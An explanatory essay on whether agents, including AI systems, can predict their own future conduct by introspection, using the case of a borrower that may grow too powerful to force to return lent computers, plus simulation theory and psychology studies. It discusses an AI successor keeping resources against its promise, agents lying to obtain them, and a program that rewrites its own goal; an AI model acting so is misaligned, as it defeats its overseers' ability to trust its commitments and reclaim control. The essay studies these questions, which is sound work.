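# Predicting Your Own Future Conduct by Introspection, and What It Is Worth When You Will Change

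## What it means to know your own policy

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own action. People do it whenever they accept an invitation or sign for a loan, and researchers now test language models (AI systems that learn from text and produce it) on the same task. One familiar method, called self-simulation, is to imagine the situation, decide as one ordinarily would, and report the choice. Philosophers have long disagreed about what sort of knowledge such a report expresses, and psychologists have measured how often such reports come true. Self-prediction is hardest when the agent will change a great deal before acting.

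Suppose a lender is willing to let a borrower, who might be a young company founder or an AI system, use its large bank of computers for ten years. By the end of the loan, the borrower will be far more capable, partly because of the loan, and nobody will be able to make it give the computers back. So the lender asks now whether the borrower will return them when the time comes. The borrower imagines that day, finds that it would hand the computers over, and answers "I would".

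### Policies, changes of policy, and successors

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation it could meet. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, write it as a function $\pi : (\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{E})^* \to \mathcal{A}$. The input is a history, which is any finite sequence of past actions (from the set $\mathcal{A}$) and observations (from the set $\mathcal{E}$), and the output is the next action. A shopkeeper who gives correct change to children and drunks alike has a policy in this sense, even though nobody could write out such a function for a person. A language model has one too, since its weights and instructions determine how it responds to each possible input.

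A policy also covers situations that never arise, and these can matter. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes a game that shows how. An agent wanders through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, pressing it earns a point and ignoring it loses one. In a room without one, the agent's action doesn't affect its score. The program runs a copy of the agent to find out whether it would have pressed a button if there had been one, then deducts a point if so and awards one if not. Always pressing therefore averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per room, and never pressing averages +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms, given 100,000 steps, averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. The lender's decision resembles the rooms without buttons, because whether the borrower gets the computers today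 depends on a part of the borrower's policy that it has not yet used.

Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own policy. A drinker who resolves to stop is attempting it, and so is someone who enters a monastery to become less attached to money. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts current methods for machines by what changes. Some update the model's parameters, which is slower and lasts longer. Others alter the scaffold around the model (prompts, memory, tools, control logic), which is quicker and easier to undo. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the purest case, though still theoretical. It is a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

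On the definition Everitt and colleagues use, ordinary learning does not change an agent's policy. A program that learns by trial and error changes its habits, but it follows a single function from histories to actions throughout, and that function includes the learning rule from the start. The borrower could therefore study for ten years, behave very differently afterwards, and still have the same policy. This is correct, but it doesn't help the lender, because the borrower cannot work out today what such a large function returns for a history they have not lived through. For forecasting, it is safer to count learning as a change of policy whenever it alters what the agent would do in a situation the agent can already describe.

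The successor is the agent that exists after a self-modification, whether or not it counts as the same individual. A fifty-year-old is the successor of the twenty-year-old who chose their career, and a retrained model is the successor of the model that produced its training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, gives royal succession as a human analogy and argues that the difference between building an heir and growing into one is shallow. For an agent that is part of the world, "the future self is not privileged" and is another part of the world to predict and influence. Predicting a successor gets harder as the gap in ability grows. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, considers the extreme case, in which an agent must reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

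### Imagining, inferring, deciding

The borrower could have reached "I would" by at least three routes, and the words sound the same whichever it took.

It could have imagined the day, as in the self-simulation above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), an entry revised in November 2026, has an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor. Katherine, standing by her son's crib, catches herself thinking "have another". She pictures a newborn in her arms, notices that the picture makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. The borrower does the same with an act in place of a wish. (On the simulation account, the mind is running its real decision-making on pretend input.)

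The borrower could instead have reasoned from past behaviour. If it has returned nine of its last ten loans, or most borrowers of its kind return theirs, it will probably return this one. This is the outside view, and it requires no introspection, since anyone with the same figures could draw the same conclusion. People may use it more than they realise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes work by Nisbett, Wilson and their co-authors, who asked shoppers why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. The stockings' position on display had influenced the choice, but the shoppers denied it. Across such studies, people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of outside observers, which suggests that both groups relied on the same common-sense psychology.

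The third route is to decide on the spot. The philosopher Victoria McGeer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge, points out that we can be excellent predictors of our own behaviour because we can make the predictions come true. A borrower that answers this way has changed its policy, or tried to, rather than discovered what it was.

There is no sharp boundary between imagining what you would do and deciding what to do. Shah and Velleman raise a similar difficulty about belief. Someone asked whether they believe a war is coming may think about geopolitics and form a new belief instead of reporting an old one. Likewise, a borrower that pictures the handover vividly enough may form a new resolution. The lender has reason to care whether the borrower was predicting its conduct or making a resolution, because a resolution is worth only as much as the borrower's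 ability to keep it, and a record of small loans is a poor guide to an enormous one.

### Introspection and privileged access

Philosophers usually define introspection narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, it concerns only your own mental states at roughly the present moment. You can know by introspection how you feel about an election, but you can't know by introspection alone that you will be depressed if your candidate loses. Philosophers of mind also generally doubt that anyone can directly introspect a character trait such as honesty, the trait the lender would most like to hear about. In the narrow sense, then, the borrower can learn its present attitude to returning the computers by introspection, but it has to infer anything beyond that.

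Work on language models needs a wider sense of introspection, because the narrower one can't cover the question "what would I do?". In the wider sense, introspection is learning about one's own mind or policy from its inner workings, and not from observed behaviour or general knowledge. Binder, Chua and colleagues, in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, rule out anything a model could have derived from its training data. For example, a model that correctly names its maker has probably just learned the name in training. It may have introspected if it correctly reports how it would answer an unusual question that nothing in its training data settles.

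Privileged access is the advantage introspection is supposed to bring. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement. *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* (Winokur, 2022) separates two ideas that this example combines. Self-knowledge is "privileged" if it is more secure than what others know about you, and "peculiar" if you get it by a method that works only on yourself. The lender should care about the first, because it has no reason to ask a borrower whose private method is no more accurate than a good credit file. For prediction, then, privileged access means that an agent can know itself better than an outsider with equal information and resources could.

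Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reserve the strong sense of introspection for systems that also represent their states as their own. A model that predicts its answer by internally computing it need not do that. This is a fair point about minds, but it matters less to the lender, who only needs the borrower to run the right computation reliably, even without any self-awareness.

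### Four links from imagination to promise

A borrower that imagines the day and then gives its word is relying on a chain of inference:

1. I imagine the situation correctly.
2. What I choose in imagination is what I would choose now, if the situation were real.
3. My successor will have the same policy in the relevant respect.
4. So I may commit myself.

Each link can fail even if the others don't. Suppose the borrower pictures a friendly handover, but when the day comes the lender is bankrupt, the creditors mean to scrap the machines, and half of the borrower's own projects run on them. The borrower's answer about the friendly handover may have been true, but the first link has failed because nobody asked it about this situation.

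At the second link, the borrower accurately pictures the situation, including what it would lose, but imagining the loss does not hurt. It therefore finds it easy to give up the computers in imagination, though it would keep the real ones even if the lender came for them tomorrow, before the borrower had changed in any way.

The third link concerns change, and Everitt and colleagues formalize the mistake. Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's policy today and $\pi_t$ the policy in force at a later time $t$. A "realistic" forecast works out the action at time $t$ from $\pi_t$. An "ignorant" forecast works out every future action from $\pi_1$, as if the agent could never alter itself. Plain self-simulation is an ignorant forecast, because the borrower can run only its current decision-making. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its goal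 with one that is always fully satisfied, after which it has no reason to play chess. A forecast from the original goal would have predicted that it would keep looking for good moves indefinitely. The borrower's policy could change in a much more ordinary way. After ten years of thought, its successor might come to believe that the terms of the loan were unjust.

The fourth link can fail even when the forecast is right. Suppose the borrower expects to return the computers because they will be obsolete in ten years. Its prediction is true, but it should not promise to return them, because a promise is meant to settle what one does even if the reasons change, and this borrower would keep the computers if they turned out to be worth keeping. Conversely, *Honorable AI*, an essay that proposes asking an AI for a promise before it improves itself, observes that a person can go on predicting that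 they won't do something they could do, even while wishing they could truthfully predict that they will.

### How much "I would" is worth

A self-report is evidence for an act only if agents who would do the act are more likely to give that report than agents who would not. A report can be sincere, or come from an agent who is usually right, without meeting this condition. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods.

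Some invented figures show why. Suppose 70% of borrowers return what they borrow. Of these keepers, 95% say "I would" when asked in advance. Of the breakers, 80% say it too. Out of 1,000 borrowers, 665 keepers and 240 breakers give the reassuring answer, so

$$P(\text{keeps} \mid \text{“I would”}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.70}{0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.80 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.665}{0.905} \approx 0.73.$$

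Hearing "I would" raises the lender's estimate that the borrower is a keeper from 70% to about 73%. The rarer answer, "I would not", changes the estimate far more. It comes from 35 keepers and 60 breakers, so a lender who hears it should drop to about 37%. For "I would" to raise the estimate to 95%, no more than about 12% of breakers could say it.

Some of the breakers who say "I would" are lying, since that answer gets them the computers, and *Honorable AI* grants that dishonourable agents will promise too. Others are sincere but wrong, because their reasoning failed at one of the first three links. Better lie detection helps only with the liars. If half of the 240 were lying and the lender could spot every one of them, the figure for the remaining "I would" answers would rise only to about 85%.

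### The equally informed outsider

In the same example, the borrowers' answers are correct 725 times in 1,000 (665 true "I would" answers and 60 true "I would not" answers). A stranger who never meets a borrower and says "it will return them" every time is correct 700 times. We can learn almost nothing about self-knowledge from accuracy alone until we know how accurate someone else could have been.

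To test whether people know their own policy, we have to compare their predictions with those of an observer who has the same information. Gilbert Ryle held that we know ourselves better than others do mainly because we are always present to watch our own behaviour. If that is the only reason, a borrower can predict whether he will repay a loan better than the lender can only because he has a longer record of his own behaviour, and the lender can ask for that record. We should therefore check whether, among borrowers with identical records, their answers about whether they will repay still help predict who does.

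Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new cases. Llama-3-70B had a 17% accuracy advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behaviour, even though GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. Both had trained on the same behaviour, so the extra accuracy must have come from something else.

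In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict their own rates. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.24 on average. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with that behaviour at 0.28, so the first correlation doesn't by itself show self-knowledge. Other tests comparing a model with an outsider have had conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict it better than other models' explanations did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in a different task, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

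A fair comparison between a self-report and an outsider's report has to match computational resources as well as information. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine a sleeper whose temperature an experimenter takes. On waking, the sleeper reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. Although the report is about the sleeper's own body, anyone in the room could have made it. Song and colleagues therefore reserve "introspection" for a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

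*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an objection to experiments like Binder's, which is that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. If similarity explains the result, a close relative of the borrower might predict the borrower's conduct nearly as well as the borrower could. That would weaken the case that self-prediction depends on introspection, but it would help the lender, who could get a second prediction from someone with no stake in the loan.

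These comparisons all concern the policy an agent has now. The borrower can run its present decision-making on an imagined case, which an outsider can't do without a copy of it. But neither the borrower nor the lender can run the borrower's successor, because it doesn't exist yet. The borrower may know more than the lender about how it intends to change, but it can tell the lender its intentions.

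## How imagining a situation yields a prediction

Most people can say within seconds what they would do if they heard a burglar in the basement, though few have met one. The philosopher Robert Gordon used this example in 1986 to introduce what philosophers now call the simulation theory, which holds that we find out what we would do by pretending to be in the situation and making the decision. Jane Heal proposed a similar view the same year, and Alvin Goldman followed in 1989. All three mainly wanted to explain how we understand other people, but the account needs little change to apply to predicting oneself.

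### Making a decision without acting on it

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, describe the mechanism more fully than those who first proposed it. A decision-making system takes a person's current beliefs and desires as input and passes its decision to the "action controllers", which organise the movements. For example, you hear a noise, come to believe there is a burglar, want to stay safe, and decide to ring the police. The action controllers then move your hand to the phone.

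Self-simulation uses the same parts in four steps:

1. You feed the decision system a pretend belief, that there is a burglar in the basement, and leave your other beliefs and desires mostly as they are.
2. The system runs as usual but "off-line", without its connection to the action controllers.
3. You read off the decision it reaches.
4. You report that decision as a forecast: "I would ring the police."

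Most of this may happen unconsciously, so that you notice only the forecast. Predicting yourself ought to be the easy case, because the mental process you run is the one whose output you want to know. Tooming (2015), in *Without pretense*, doubts that pretend desires are a separate kind of mental state from real ones. Predicting your own conduct next week avoids this difficulty, because you can use your real desires and pretend only about the facts.

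Stich and Nichols compare simulating a decision to testing a model plane in a wind tunnel. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or can build a model and watch it. The engineer needs a little theory to know which properties of the plane to copy, but doesn't have to calculate how the air will move around it. Similarly, someone who simulates a decision doesn't need to know how they make decisions. If the human decision system has a quirk that nobody has noticed, the simulation will have it too.

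### Consulting a theory instead

Stich and Nichols described the off-line mechanism in order to argue against it. They think we predict behaviour using folk psychology, a largely unconscious body of information about how minds work. When you imagine a plane in a wind tunnel, no real air flows over it, so the imagined plane behaves like a real one only if your stored knowledge about planes guides it. Imagining yourself on the basement stairs may work the same way. You would then be predicting your behaviour from what you believe about people in general and about yourself in particular, though it could feel exactly like making a decision. *Second Thoughts on Simulation* treats these two accounts as the only plausible ones available.

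Some of Stich and Nichols's best evidence comes from experiments on children by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues. A child and another person looked into a container and agreed that it held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one nut into an opaque bag, out of the other person's sight, and told that person about the move. Four-year-olds in this position themselves worked out what was in the bag, yet a substantial majority of them said the other person did not know. If they had run their own reasoning on the other person's information, they would have answered correctly. Stich and Nichols conclude that the children had learned one piece of folk psychology, that seeing gives people knowledge, but had not yet learned that inference does too.

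### The argument from error

If a simulation reproduces the quirks of the decision system and a theory leaves out any quirks its owner doesn't know about, we should be able to tell from people's mistakes which one they use. Stich and Nichols first turned this argument against the simulation theory. Saxe (2005) developed it in *Against simulation* with the analogy of a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above a pool. Many people who draw the path of an inner tube leaving the slide draw it still curving through the air, and almost nobody draws it curving the other way. Someone who sent a miniature tube down a scale model would also make mistakes, but they would scatter evenly around the true landing point. Saxe takes errors that all lean one way as a sign of a false theory.

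Our predictions about people are often wrong in a consistent direction. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and then asked them to predict their spouse's answers. People took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but predicted that their spouse would claim more of the good and less of the bad. If they had made the prediction by imagining how they would answer themselves, they would have expected an even-handed answer, since they had just given one. In other settings people err the opposite way and expect too much good sense. Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed orders to give a stranger electric shocks, became famous because hardly anyone expects the result.

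Defenders of simulation can reply that the mechanism was sound but the predictor gave it the wrong inputs. Let $D$ be a person's decision system, $s$ the situation as they will experience it, and $s'$ the situation as they imagine it. They will do $D(s)$. A simulator predicts $D(s')$, and someone consulting a theory $T$ predicts $T(s')$. The simulator can be wrong only if $s'$ differs from $s$, but the theorist can be wrong even when $s' = s$, because $T$ is not $D$.

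Saxe agrees that bad inputs explain some errors, such as our habit of assuming that other people know what we know. Other errors are harder to explain this way. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult watched someone move a bead under cover from a dish of red and green beads into a bag. Only the child knew that the bead was green. When the experimenter asked what colour the adult thought it was, most four-year-olds answered "red". A child who simulated the adult's ignorance would have said that the adult didn't know, and one who forgot to set aside their own knowledge would have said "green". The answer "red" fits neither case, but it follows from a simple false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

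The bead experiment is stronger evidence than the general point about one-sided errors, because inputs can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Anyone who imagines a burglar from a warm armchair feels less fear than they would on the stairs, so they will consistently overestimate their courage. Similarly, a scale model with less friction than the real slide would overshoot every time. One-sided errors therefore show that people are using a theory only if no plausible gap in the inputs could have produced them.

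Two kinds of experiment would help to separate the explanations. The first improves the inputs without changing people's beliefs about psychology, for instance by having them make the forecast at night, in the house, with a recording of footsteps. If the error shrinks, the inputs were causing it. The second keeps the imagined situation the same but changes those beliefs, perhaps by telling people that most householders freeze. This news should not affect a prediction made purely by simulation. Stich and Nichols call a prediction that does shift with such beliefs "cognitively penetrable", and they count penetrability as evidence that the person is using a theory. The test isn't perfect, because someone who hears that householders freeze may then imagine the footsteps more vividly.

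The two sides have since moved closer together. By 1997, in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols no longer thought it useful to ask which theory was right, because "simulation" had become a label for too many different processes. Some of these plainly exist. For example, you can predict how hard other people will find a puzzle by doing it yourself. But they still considered it controversial that people make predictions by running their own decision system on pretend inputs. They later suggested that accurate predictions probably come from simulation and inaccurate ones from theory. Saxe disagrees, since a good rule of thumb is also accurate most of the time. Many researchers now accept a mixture, in which a theory selects the inputs and the person's own mental processes then work on them, though *Defending simulation theory against the argument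 from error* argues that simulation can explain systematic mistakes without help from a theory. Self-prediction seems most likely to be a mixture too, because imagining a situation first requires some view of which features matter.

### Pretending not to know

Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) studied how people simulate themselves by asking them to pretend not to know something. They had 500 adults play Battleship, a game of finding hidden ships on a grid. Each person played five games normally and five in which they could see the ships throughout but earned a bonus for playing as if they couldn't. They needed 15.83 clicks on average when pretending and 16.05 when playing for real. Another 501 people played Hangman, guessing a word letter by letter. Those who already knew the word slightly overdid the pretence, making 2.80 wrong guesses against 1.94 in real games. But they made the most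 mistakes on the words that were hardest for real players, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Other participants who watched replays could not tell pretence from real play.

Statistical analysis could distinguish pretended games from real ones. Pretenders overacted, fell into stereotyped patterns, and made poorer use of what each guess had revealed. Players who knew that the hidden fruit was a papaya also failed to allow for how quickly "banana" would have come to mind if they hadn't known. Mazor and colleagues conclude that people run a simplified model of their own minds rather than the actual mental processes. They also considered whether players had put the answer out of their minds and then played normally, but only 42 players described doing this, and the main results held without them.

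If Mazor and colleagues are right, the usual picture of self-simulation needs correcting. The borrower who imagines handing back the computers may be using a simplified model of itself, which could be good enough to fool an audience and still contain errors the borrower can't detect. The games were also a fairly mild test. Players had to act as if they didn't know something, but nothing tempted or frightened them, and the lender has most reason to worry about temptation.

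### Where each step can fail

The most obvious failures occur when the imagined situation leaves out something that would affect the person's behaviour. Someone who pictures taking part in Milgram's experiment will think of the victim and the switch, but may forget the experimenter standing beside them and calmly insisting that they go on. Emotions are even harder to imagine accurately, because an imagined threat produces only a weak version of the fear a real one would cause. People also leave out whatever they don't realise will influence them, so gaps in their folk psychology can make a simulation inaccurate from the start.

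Even a perfect description of the situation is not enough if the decision system will be in a different state when the day comes. A drinker who plans their evening after breakfast is rested and has no craving. In principle they could add the craving as another pretend input, but it isn't clear that anyone can produce a craving on request. Running the system off-line may also change how it works, even in trivial matters. Aronowitz and Lombrozo's *Learning through Simulation* describes an experiment in which people either drew a line to an ellipse or only imagined drawing it. When imagining, they preferred to end the line at the tip of the ellipse, but with a real pen they tended to take a shorter path. A real movement takes effort, and people seem to try to save effort only when they actually have to move.

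People can also simulate the wrong person. They ask what they ought to do, or what the person they hope to be would do, and report the answer as a forecast. This mistake is hard to notice in oneself because the ideal self has the same memories and most of the same opinions. The resulting errors tend to be flattering, so they are easy to confuse with errors from failing to imagine the temptation. Researchers could distinguish the two by separately asking people what they should do. If people's forecasts follow those answers even after researchers make the temptation vivid, they are probably simulating their ideal selves.

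A person may also reach the right decision in imagination but misread it. Langland-Hassan, in *Self-Knowledge and Imagination*, asks how someone with zombies in mind knows that they are imagining zombies, and not supposing, remembering or wishing for them. Similarly, someone who pictures themselves happily returning the computers might have made a decision in pretence or might be daydreaming. The outcome of a real choice can expose a misreading. Miyamoto, Rushworth and Shea, in *Imagining the future self through thought experiments*, point out that people evaluating imagined choices have only their own estimates of probability and confidence to go on. Confidence can become less accurate even when the ability it concerns is intact. When researchers temporarily silenced an area at the front of the brain in macaques, the animals recognised new images as well as before but became worse at judging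 whether they had been right.

Imagining what you will do may change what you do, even if the forecast is accurate. *Simulation does not just inform choice, it changes choice* (2023) argues that imagining one future makes it seem more plausible and easier to call to mind than the alternatives, so people become more likely to choose it.

### Reading one's own mind as one reads others

The best-known evidence against trusting the read-out is the stockings experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977. Paul, McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Modal Prospection*, add that the four stockings were identical, and that people were more likely to pick a stocking the later they looked at it. No one mentioned the order in any of the eighty reasons given, and only one person accepted that it could have mattered.

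This result is stronger evidence against people's ability to explain their choices than against their ability to predict them, though it is often taken to show that we don't know our own minds. A participant who imagined looking at the four stockings one after another might well have "chosen" the last without knowing why, which is how a simulation is supposed to work. People go wrong earlier, when they set up the situation they will imagine. Someone who is sure that order makes no difference will picture the stockings side by side, and so leave out the order of viewing, which was going to decide the choice.

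The philosopher Peter Carruthers concludes more generally that self-knowledge is self-interpretation. Rimkevičius (2019), in *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*, defends the theory and divides it into four claims. A single mental faculty attributes thoughts to ourselves and to other people. It evolved for understanding others. It receives only sensory information, which in our own case includes mental images, inner speech and bodily feelings. It has to interpret this information to work out what we have judged or decided. On this view, a person who imagines the burglar hears an inner voice say "I'd ring the police", perhaps feels some relief, and infers that they have made a decision. Carruthers calls the process "not very reliable" and leaves open whether it is any more reliable than our knowledge of other people.

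Philosophers and psychologists disagree sharply about the theory, and the evidence from children is hard to reconcile with it. The theory predicts that children who can't yet attribute a given state to others can't attribute it to themselves either. In another of Wimmer's experiments, most three-year-olds said that a child who had just looked into a box did not know what was in it, but they almost never made that mistake about themselves. Wimmer and colleagues think the children answered the question about themselves by checking whether they could name the object. A defender of Carruthers could reply that this check involves no thought about knowledge, and so is not real self-attribution.

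Self-prediction could still be useful even if Carruthers is right. Only the borrower has access to its inner speech and mental images, and if its actual decision-making produces them, they are good evidence about what it will do. The borrower would then have better evidence than the lender, though it would interpret that evidence in the same fallible way that the lender interprets the borrower's behaviour.

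### What an imagined choice can teach

People can learn something by consulting only what is already in their heads, as an example from Aronowitz and Lombrozo shows. Two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, hold water to the same level. Many people answer wrongly when asked which would spill first if both were tipped at the same rate. If they close their eyes, hold out their hands as if gripping the glasses, and tilt until they think the water would spill, they often correctly conclude that the wide one spills first. There was no water to observe, and they need not have reasoned from premises they could state. Aronowitz and Lombrozo therefore treat simulation as a distinct way of learning, one that can yield an answer even when the learner cannot tell what it is based on.

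A simulation inherits any errors in the model that produced it. A golfer with a biased sense of the swing, for example, will imagine every ball landing further left than it would. Aronowitz and Lombrozo think repeated simulation can improve a model, and some machine-learning systems train themselves partly on imagined experience. But Aronowitz and Lombrozo also argue that the golfer needs real shots to discover this bias, because only a real shot can land somewhere other than where the golfer imagined. The same should hold for promises. Mentally rehearsing the return of the computers a hundred times could make the borrower more confident without making the model more accurate, but returning something valuable once, when doing so was a real sacrifice, would test the model.

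The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman has worked with L. A. Paul and John McCoy on how people predict choices they have never faced. They start from research suggesting that we predict how cups fall and balls collide using something like the quick, approximate physics engine of a computer game. They propose that we also have a "self simulator", which predicts our choices from our beliefs about our own values and about how we plan. Unlike Goldman's mechanism, it need not use the mental processes that would make the real decision. They add that it is too early to say which kind of simulation people use, and that they may use more than one.

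On their account, we often imagine the choice first and then infer our preference from it. A person pictures taking the red pill, notices that they took it, and concludes that they care about the truth more than they had thought. Paul and colleagues gave people ten fantastical choices, such as whether to become a vampire or to explore the universe with aliens. Afterwards, 75% of a sample of the US public and 53% of the philosophers said that they had learned something about themselves. This shows that imagined choices can surprise people, but not that what they learned was true, because nobody could offer them the same choices in real life and compare the results.

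### Whether this is introspection

Felix Binder, who led the experiments in which Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, has argued that self-simulation counts as introspection. Suppose you imagine facing the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. If you find that you would pull the lever, you have learned something you may not have known about how far you judge acts by their consequences. A model can learn about its values in the same way by working out whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

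Critics answer that a hypothetical question is only the original question reworded. Suppose someone asks a model, "If you had to name the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the third letter of your answer?" The model can ignore the "if", settle on Honduras as the next country, and reply "n". That takes two steps of reasoning, like naming the mother of the forty-second US president without first saying "Bill Clinton", and neither step is about the model. Binder and his co-authors reply that models do poorly on such questions until they have had training, which would be strange if the two questions were the same. This reply doesn't settle the matter, because the training may only have taught the models to ignore the "if".

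The objection would also rule out much of what people ordinarily count as knowing their own minds. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that you find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule, which Langland-Hassan discusses: if p, believe that you believe that p. Someone who follows the rule considers only the world but still learns something true about themselves. A reworded question can teach an agent about itself in the same way, if the answer depends on the agent. An agent's opinion on whether a website should charge for subscriptions might reveal something about the agent, whereas its naming the capital of France would not.

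Some critics want evidence that a system can do something more demanding, which is to predict its decisions from a summary of itself without running through each one. For example, a person who knows that they hate violent films can predict that they would pan a slasher film without composing the review in their head. This is a weak test of privileged access, because anyone who had read the person's earlier reviews could make the same prediction. The ability would still be useful to a borrower facing ten years of decisions, which are far too many to rehearse one by one.

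Whether rewording spoils a forecast depends on what the agent is predicting. When a model predicts which country it would name, rewording need not spoil the forecast, because the conduct is itself an answer and the model can reproduce it by working out that answer. The borrower, however, is predicting whether it would give up a large bank of computers. If it turns "would you return them?" into "is returning them the right thing to do?", it can answer sincerely and from its own values, but the lender learns only what the borrower thinks is right.

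## How well people predict their own conduct

Psychologists can check self-predictions by asking people what they will do and then watching them. More often they ask one group to imagine a situation and put a similar group into it, partly because predicting your own conduct can change it, as Steven Sherman showed in 1980. Comparing separate groups shows whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, but not whether the people who said "I would" were more likely to do it than the people who said "I wouldn't". Someone relying on an individual's forecast, such as a lender, needs to know both.

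### Generosity

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked Cornell University students before an annual charity daffodil sale whether they would buy at least one flower, and 83% said yes. The students expected 56% of their peers to buy one, and 43% did. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, 84% predicted that they would cooperate. Students expected 64% of others to cooperate, and 61% of real players did. Students also expected to give away $2.44 of a $5 payment and thought others would give $1.83. The average was actually $1.53.

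At most 52% of the students who predicted they would buy a daffodil did so (43 of every 83), and that assumes every buyer had predicted it. The students could have forecast their own behavior much more accurately by using their estimate of how many other students would buy one.

Epley and Dunning found that people use information about how others behaved when they predict other people's behavior, but largely ignore it when they predict their own. The simulation theory would lead us to expect this, but it doesn't prove simulation, because someone with a theory that they are kinder than average would ignore that information too.

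In 2014 The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, described several studies that found the same result for giving to charity, cooperating and voting, though Dunning and his collaborators ran most of them. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller reported in 2008 that people from collectivist cultures predicted their own generosity more accurately than people from individualist ones, so the size of the error probably depends on upbringing.

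### Harassment and racist remarks

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine a job interview in which a man in his thirties asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The researchers then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women who wanted it. Half were asked the harassing questions, and the other half were asked equally surprising but harmless ones, such as whether people found them morbid.

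| Response to the harassing questions | Imagined (197 women) | Real (25 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Reported it to a supervisor | 6% | 0% |
| Ignored the harassment | 32% | 52% |
| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |

Of the real applicants, 36% asked the interviewer why he wanted to know, but most of those waited until he invited questions at the end. The instructions had told the women who imagined the interview to write how they thought they would react, not how they should. They may have described an ideal self anyway.

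The applicants were older on average than the women who imagined the interview, and they had answered an advertisement for a job. Fear was also measured differently. The women who imagined the interview described their feelings in writing, while the applicants rated a list of moods, which probably makes any given mood easier to report. But that should have raised reported anger too, and the applicants reported less anger. The harassed applicants were also more afraid than those who were asked the harmless questions, so the strain of a job interview can't account for all of their fear. Among the harassed applicants, those who were more afraid confronted the interviewer less (a correlation of −0.40), while anger was almost unrelated to confrontation (0.05).

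Woodzicka and LaFrance cite an earlier laboratory study with a similar result. Swim and Hyers exposed women to a sexist remark, and 45% of those who thought about confronting the speaker said nothing.

In 2009, Kerry Kawakami and colleagues compared predicted and actual responses to racism among 120 participants who were not Black. Some participants sat in a waiting room where a Black actor gently bumped a white actor's knee on his way out. The white actor then said nothing, made a racist comment or used a racial slur. Other participants read about the scene or watched it on video and predicted how they would respond. They expected to be very upset, and only about 17% thought they would choose the white man as their partner for a later task after hearing him say something racist. Of those who were in the room, 63% chose him, and they reported little distress.

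National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* points out that nobody asked the witnesses to confront the speaker, so the experiment measured something milder than standing up to a racist. People still overestimated their reactions. A later review of research on racism and sexism, *Confronting intergroup bias* (Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino, 2019), concludes that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them.

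People mispredicted different emotions in the two experiments. Women in the interview study did not expect fear to keep them quiet, while Kawakami's forecasters expected outrage that did not occur.

### Paying to spare someone pain

The lender's question is mostly about temptation, and FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) came closest to testing it in *What we say and what we do*. They gave each of 20 people a £20 note and told them that a stranger in another room was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 on each shock to weaken or cancel it. A button would multiply whatever money they had left by a random number up to ten, so they could take home as much as £200. (The stranger was an actor, and the video participants watched was a recording of real shocks.) Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do.

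People with real money kept £12.52 on average, while those who imagined having it said they would keep £1.53. Everyone with real money kept some of it, but only 7% of those who imagined it said they would.

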